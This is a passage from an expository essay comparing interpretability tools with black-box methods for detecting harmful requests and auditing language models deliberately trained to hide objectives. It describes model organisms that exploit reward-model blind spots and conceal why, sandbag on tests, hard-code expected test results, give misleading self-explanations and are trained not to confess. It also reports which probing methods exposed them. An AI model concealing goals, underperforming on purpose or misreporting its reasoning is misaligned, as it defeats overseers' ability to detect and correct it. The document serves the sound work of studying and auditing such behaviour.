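In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put a lot of work into SAEs, reported a similar result on a task with a clearer practical use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, even those containing a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the model's safety training. They chose the task because people outside interpretability care about it and because they expected SAEs to handle unfamiliar requests better than probes would.

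They trained their detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 that came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones. One asked the model to repeat a harmful-looking passage in capital letters, which doesn't require doing what the passage says.

A plain probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too few conversations, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the originals, apparently because the reconstruction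 had lost information that helps to identify harmful intent.

The probe has an advantage because it can use any direction in the activations. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts inside the model rather than a single one. A probe with enough labelled examples can learn that mixture, whereas an SAE classifier has to build it from a few features that the SAE learned for another purpose. Smith and colleagues say they can't tell whether the SAE failed to learn the right concept or the model has no such concept.

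The best detector in this project was a plain probe, but SAEs helped the team clean its training data. From the SAE features, the team noticed that the harmful and harmless training requests were formatted differently. For instance, one kind ended in brackets more often than the other. The team removed these differences before training the final detectors, which slightly favoured the plain probe because it might otherwise have learned to detect brackets. The researchers think they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

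The team gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, though it still considered SAEs useful for exploring mysterious failures. It was more enthusiastic about probes, because they need so little compute that they can be used to monitor models for unsafe behaviour.

### Did interpretability have a chance?

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the team had chosen tasks where interpretability had little chance of winning. This fits Marks's rule of thumb that standard training is hard to beat on problems that are easy to trigger and recognise. If someone can already name a concept and supply thousands of labelled examples, the hardest part of what an SAE might do is already done.

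The objection is right that losing a hopeless contest reveals little about a method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we think there is a 50% chance that SAEs capture a model's real concepts. On a well-chosen task, an SAE might have a 60% chance of beating a probe if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. A loss then lowers our estimate to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

On a nearly hopeless task, the chances of winning might be 10% and 5%. A loss then lowers the estimate only to about 49%.

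However, the researchers had plausible reasons to expect SAEs to win when they chose these tasks. Smith and colleagues were looking for a task where SAEs might have an edge, and Kantamneni and colleagues made their tasks harder specifically to give SAEs an advantage. Both groups later saw reasons for doubt, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might help a classifier only slightly. The objection therefore relies partly on hindsight. It is more convincing against the steering test in *AxBench*, because anyone could have guessed that a model trained to follow instructions would respond well to a prompt.

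Even where the objection succeeds, it narrows what people can claim for SAEs. Anyone who raises it concedes that SAEs are a poor choice for detecting a known concept when labelled examples are available, and claims only that they may be useful for finding something nobody has thought of. Many people had hoped for more. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find realistic tasks on which they beat the baselines. One commenter concluded from such results that the original success is weaker evidence that SAEs work, and that there are fewer tasks than expected on which any interpretability method can win.

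The exceptions include a 2024 experiment, cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which, when labelled examples were scarce, switching off SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. The DeepMind team considered such tasks somewhat niche, partly because regular expressions are a simple concept that SAEs probably capture easily. SAE features were less effective than the baselines, however, in an experiment on removing knowledge about biological weapons.

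Defenders who think the tasks were badly chosen can make the objection testable by naming better ones before anyone runs the comparison. Cleaning a dataset is an obvious candidate, since SAEs helped both teams with it. Organisers could give two groups the same dataset without telling them its flaws, provide one group with an SAE and the other with a plain probe, and record how long each takes to find the flaws.

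## What tests with hidden behaviours have found

Someone who checks a new model for hidden flaws usually doesn't know what they are looking for, unlike a team that trains a classifier to spot harmful requests. To study that situation, researchers build a model organism, a model they deliberately train to have some hidden property. They then run an auditing game, in which investigators who don't know the property try to discover it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can score the investigators and compare those who have tools for examining the model's internals with those who don't.

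### Four teams and one hidden objective

The chocolate recipes come from the best-known game of this kind, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Language models learn partly from reward models, programs that grade their answers and have blind spots. Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents describing such blind spots, then trained it to exploit some of them and conceal why. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

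Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams could use several methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts that tricked the model into revealing its objective, and searches of the training data. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) call SAEs one of several techniques in the game, but say the teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

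The game can't support giving the credit to SAEs, because no team had the weights without the data or the data without the weights:

| | Without training data | With training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Without weights** | One team, which failed | No team |
| **With weights** | No team | Three teams, which all succeeded |

The data alone might have been enough, since a team that searched them could come across documents about the faults of reward models and guess the rest without looking inside the model. Chance might also explain why the team with the least access failed. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team.

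Anthropic's later test of its describing tool helps fill the lower left cell. Auditors who could use the model's internals but not its training data succeeded at most 15% of the time, which suggests that access to the data explains much of the success in 2025. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different auditors and budgets.

Auditors without a model's weights can also have more or less access to it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a study of models trained to keep secrets, counts a method as black-box if it only feeds text into a model and samples text from it. This includes methods that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, such as making the model write the user's next message, which Marks and colleagues introduced for auditing. A model that has learned not to confess when it replies as an assistant may still reveal what it knows when it writes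 as the user. One team's failure with black-box methods is therefore weak evidence of what the best ones could have done.

A second game concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The rules of the game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) barred the investigating team from trying to identify the organisers' original models, because comparing scores with the originals would have exposed the sandbagging. The team also couldn't compare the suspect models with one another, though it could use a weaker model that it knew to be harmless. According to *AuditBench*, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. The rules make sense for outside evaluators who receive a single finished model, but they remove a realistic baseline for a developer, who would normally have earlier versions to compare.

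### Hidden rules and false explanations

*Pando*, the benchmark that gave the elicitation confounder its name, asks how much an internal tool adds once an investigator has seen a model's answers and its own account of them. The experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a decision, such as whether to buy a car, and describe each case by ten facts, such as brand, colour and price. They then draw up a random rule, in the form of a decision tree, that depends on between one and four of those facts.
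2. They train a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 100,000 examples and keep it only if it gets more than 95% of new cases right.
3. They vary what the model learns to say about itself. Some models learn to follow each answer with the true reason. Others learn only to answer yes or no. The rest learn to give a confident reason based on facts that play no part in the rule.
4. An agent sees ten random cases with the model's answers. It may also receive one extra item, which is either the output of a single interpretability tool on the same ten cases or the model's own continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because".
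5. The agent writes down the rule it thinks the model follows. A second language model applies that rule to 90 further cases, and the score is the share of the model's answers it predicts.

With three kinds of decision, four levels of difficulty, three kinds of explanation and 20 models for each combination, this makes 720 models.

The researchers also prove a limit on what any tool could add:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

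Here X is a new case and Y is the model's yes or no answer to it. D is the record of ten cases and answers, V is the explanation drawn from the model, and W is the tool's output. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has X and the items in brackets. I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, the average information W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. Its unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

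A tool whose output carries 0.005 nats of new information can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, because the limit is the square root of half the new information (√0.0025 = 0.05). If the answers and the explanation already contain everything the tool reveals, the limit is zero.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer. A tool can therefore help only by changing how likely each answer looks, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the average size of that change.

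The limit applies to ideal predictors, and real agents waste information. A tool that merely repeats what is in D in a clearer form adds nothing for an ideal predictor but might help a real one. The results, given here as percentages of answers predicted correctly, suggest that this matters:

| What the agent had besides the ten cases | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
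|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's continuation of "yes, because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, with a tree-searching program in place of the agent | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

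Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way. Plain gradients measure how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each part of the input, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would predict. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another and the output.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them why was the best method. Relevance patching added 4.7 points to the agent's score with the ten cases alone when the models gave no explanation, and 3.7 when they gave a false one. Plain gradients added 2.9 and 2.6 points, respectively. None of the other internal tools in the table gave a reliable gain in any condition.

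The tree-searching program had no access to the model's internals. It generated many decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten cases and took a majority vote. When explanations were misleading, its score came within 0.2 points of that of relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it assumed that the hidden rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But its score shows that the ten cases contained more information than the agent extracted from them, so part of the apparent gain from gradients may have come from making up for the agent's weak reasoning about the answers.

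Gradients seem to work because they track what affects the decision. Each method scored the importance of each fact. In a subset of the models, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depended mostly on which fact was being scored. Relevance patching was also much better at identifying the right facts than its gain in accuracy suggests. Agents often worked out that price mattered, for example, but not what the threshold was.

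An auditor who can choose the questions might get similar information without gradients, by changing one fact at a time and watching the answer. *Pando* doesn't allow this, because its ten cases are random. The small number of cases also favours internal tools. With only three cases, relevance patching was about ten points ahead of the cases alone when there was no truthful explanation, and the gap narrowed as the number of cases grew. The value of relevance patching therefore depends partly on how easily an auditor can question the model.

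The researchers had a coding agent test 78 variants over about 25 hours to look for a better method. Its best design combined relevance patching with clearer prompts and automatic checks of candidate rules. This design beat relevance patching alone by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error, and the agent found no new source of information inside the models.

### Fifty-six models that won't confess

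Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses a language-model agent, which can run the same investigation many times with different tools. Its hidden behaviours are also closer to the ones that worry people. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

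The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The resulting models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method trained them to imitate replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised replies that did. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of training models not to reveal them gave 56 models.

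The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and each setup gave it one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
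| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods that the researchers had scaffolded, meaning a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without the helper, the same methods were useless, mainly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the investigations that offered text completion (giving the model raw text to continue, with no sign that it is in a conversation), the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

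This explains the gap between the plain and scaffolded versions, but it also makes the comparison with internal tools harder to judge. The limit of 25,000 tokens covered only what the agent wrote, so when a helper tool ran dozens of extra prompts, they did not count. The internal tools also had uncounted help, since the researchers ran them on 50 standard prompts and used a language model to filter the SAE results. An equal budget, as the uplift formula uses the term, would have to include all of this work.

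The scaffolded tools did best on models that had learned from documents. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of investigations of those models when they had the milder training and 82.6% when they had the stronger. Since its overall rate was 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model that has read thousands of documents about its own behaviour will probably produce something similar when asked to continue a page. Getting a model to write the user's messages can expose its training in the same way. One model that flattered Anthropic researchers invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 14 of 16 investigations, while none of the internal tools helped with that behaviour.

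These black-box methods work partly by recovering the training data, which was also one of the routes in the 2025 game. They are a fair baseline for auditing a model whose flaw comes from a concentrated set of examples, but a flaw that emerges gradually from millions of ordinary examples may leave no such text to recover.

Internal tools helped on the easiest models. On models trained on documents and given the milder confession training, five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same milder training. On models given the stronger confession training, the agent's success rate was about 3.5 to 4 points lower with the tools than with ordinary chat alone, whether the behaviour had been planted through documents or conversations. The researchers had refined their tools on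 12 models that had all received the milder training, which may have worsened these results.

In one *AuditBench* case, interpretability appears necessary only if the SAE is compared with the ordinary agent alone. A model trained on documents expressed doubts about AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The ordinary agent discovered this once in 16 attempts. With an SAE, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded eight times. Without interpretability, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded 15 times. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded 14 times.

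Even a tool that finds the right clue doesn't always help the agent. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code, the SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Tools can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Petri's conversations raised the number of investigations in which the agent found one behaviour from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number for another behaviour from 60 to 37.

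*Pando* also objects that *AuditBench* makes it hard to isolate what an internal tool adds, because investigators can question a model as often as their budget allows and nobody controls what the model reveals. This is a problem for anyone measuring the information in a tool's output, but it matters less to an auditor choosing which tools to use, who will question the model anyway.

### From planted quirks to natural behaviour

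All these results depend on how the organisers planted the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with small models and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by up to seven methods and adjusted the training until the resulting models showed it about equally often. They then used four internal tools to try to read the quirk from the models' activations.

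Versions that behaved alike differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. A model organism is usually made by training a finished model further on the quirk. When the researchers instead worked the quirk into the model's original training, the model was often harder to interpret. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another quirky model were generally much harder still. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. They also excluded one group of models because a language model could partly guess the quirk from ordinary outputs, which would have made the internal tools look better than they were.

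Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had another model flag strange answers. An agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B answered that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to one, so Gemma had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

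Such experiments supplied 1,294 test questions about whether a given edit would change Gemma's behaviour. An agent that saw only the transcript scored an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.808 with Anthropic's describing tool, and 0.812 with an SAE. The tools changed the agent's answers, but the benefits and harms cancelled out. With the describing tool, the agent correctly recognised more of the edits that made no difference (81%, up from 74%) but fewer of the edits that did (63%, down from 73%).

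For example, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. The describing tool's output was full of references to famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the describing tool, the agent noticed where the name appeared in the prompt and got the answer right.

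The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they almost never connected them. They stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. An investigator can find a planted quirk without that link. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, the word may show up in its activations even when nothing in the prompt relates to it, and the investigator only has to notice that it doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually one of many things already in the prompt.

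Better investigators might get more out of the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests that a model should struggle to hide deception from a capable enough agent with a wide range of tools, though it acknowledges that activation oracles have given agents no clear gains so far. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such an effect by repeating the test with agents from three companies and letting Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings, but no tool improved on the transcript. With the describing tool, the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

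A larger gap in the study is that all three of its tools read activations. It didn't test gradient methods, the only internal tools that helped in *Pando*. It also excluded steering and other interventions, which would have come close to giving away the answer.

The same study contains the most direct evidence on the language-switching case. Defenders of the describing tool say it is mainly good for generating hypotheses, so Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which it had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. Both models had finished training before the cases were published.

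| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, right on first guess | Opus 4.1, right within three | Opus 4.5, right on first guess | Opus 4.5, right within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering English prompts in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring a wrong result from a calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme in advance | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
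| Wavering between a right and a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the language-switching case, then, a chatbot could have suggested looking for badly translated training data. This weakens the claim that researchers needed activation readings to think of it. But the test isn't blind, because the people who described the behaviours knew the causes and could have hinted at them without stating them. The readings may also have helped researchers decide which guess to check first.

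Training may also damage model organisms in ways that distort the comparison. *How to train your model organism* re-examined the *Pando* models and found that many had lost general abilities. One that had learned to answer only yes or no wrote nothing when asked for its reasons. A black-box method can't get much from such a model because the model no longer writes sentences, not because it is concealing anything.

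The researchers trained new models with the rules of 80 of these models, using a gentler method that rewards a model for preferring one answer to another instead of making it copy the answer. This restored most of the lost abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage may have made some internal tools less effective, as well as the black-box baseline.

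They also built models with biases that a medical system could plausibly pick up, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. They trained only the models' choice of answer, not their reasoning. An auditing agent then examined 163 of these models. All three internal tools helped it find a racial bias, but when the bias was about age, steering towards honesty lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

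More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to read. Among models with the racial bias, those that kept more medical knowledge showed more signs of the bias in their activations (correlation 0.49), but among models with the gender bias, those that stayed better at conversation showed fewer (−0.40). These are only correlations, and they offer no simple way to correct earlier results for the damage to the models.

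### When models reveal their reasons

Black-box methods did well in these studies largely because the models revealed what they were doing, either in their written reasoning, as in the medical audits, or when asked for an explanation, as in *Pando*.

That advantage depends on the explanations being truthful. When the *Pando* models gave misleading ones, the score of an agent that relied on the explanations fell from 81.8% to 73.1%, while relevance patching barely changed, from 79.4% to 78.7%. Relevance patching therefore went from 2.4 points behind to 5.6 points ahead, almost entirely because the other method got worse. An investigator who distrusted the explanations and studied only the answers would have scored 75.0%, which reduces relevance patching's lead to 3.7 points.

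Internal tools did not gain from concealment in *AuditBench* either. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, the scaffolded black-box tools lost most of their advantage, but the internal tools did worse than ordinary chat. Both kinds of tool depended on traces that this training made harder to find.

Segerie, who forecast that prompting would find deception first, also hoped that dangerous systems would plan in readable English. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. Written reasoning can already mislead in ordinary use. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their search on models that reason before answering, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the visible reasoning, which sometimes misrepresented the cause. Even so, the three activation-reading tools added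 nothing to what the transcript showed on the reasoning model they tested.
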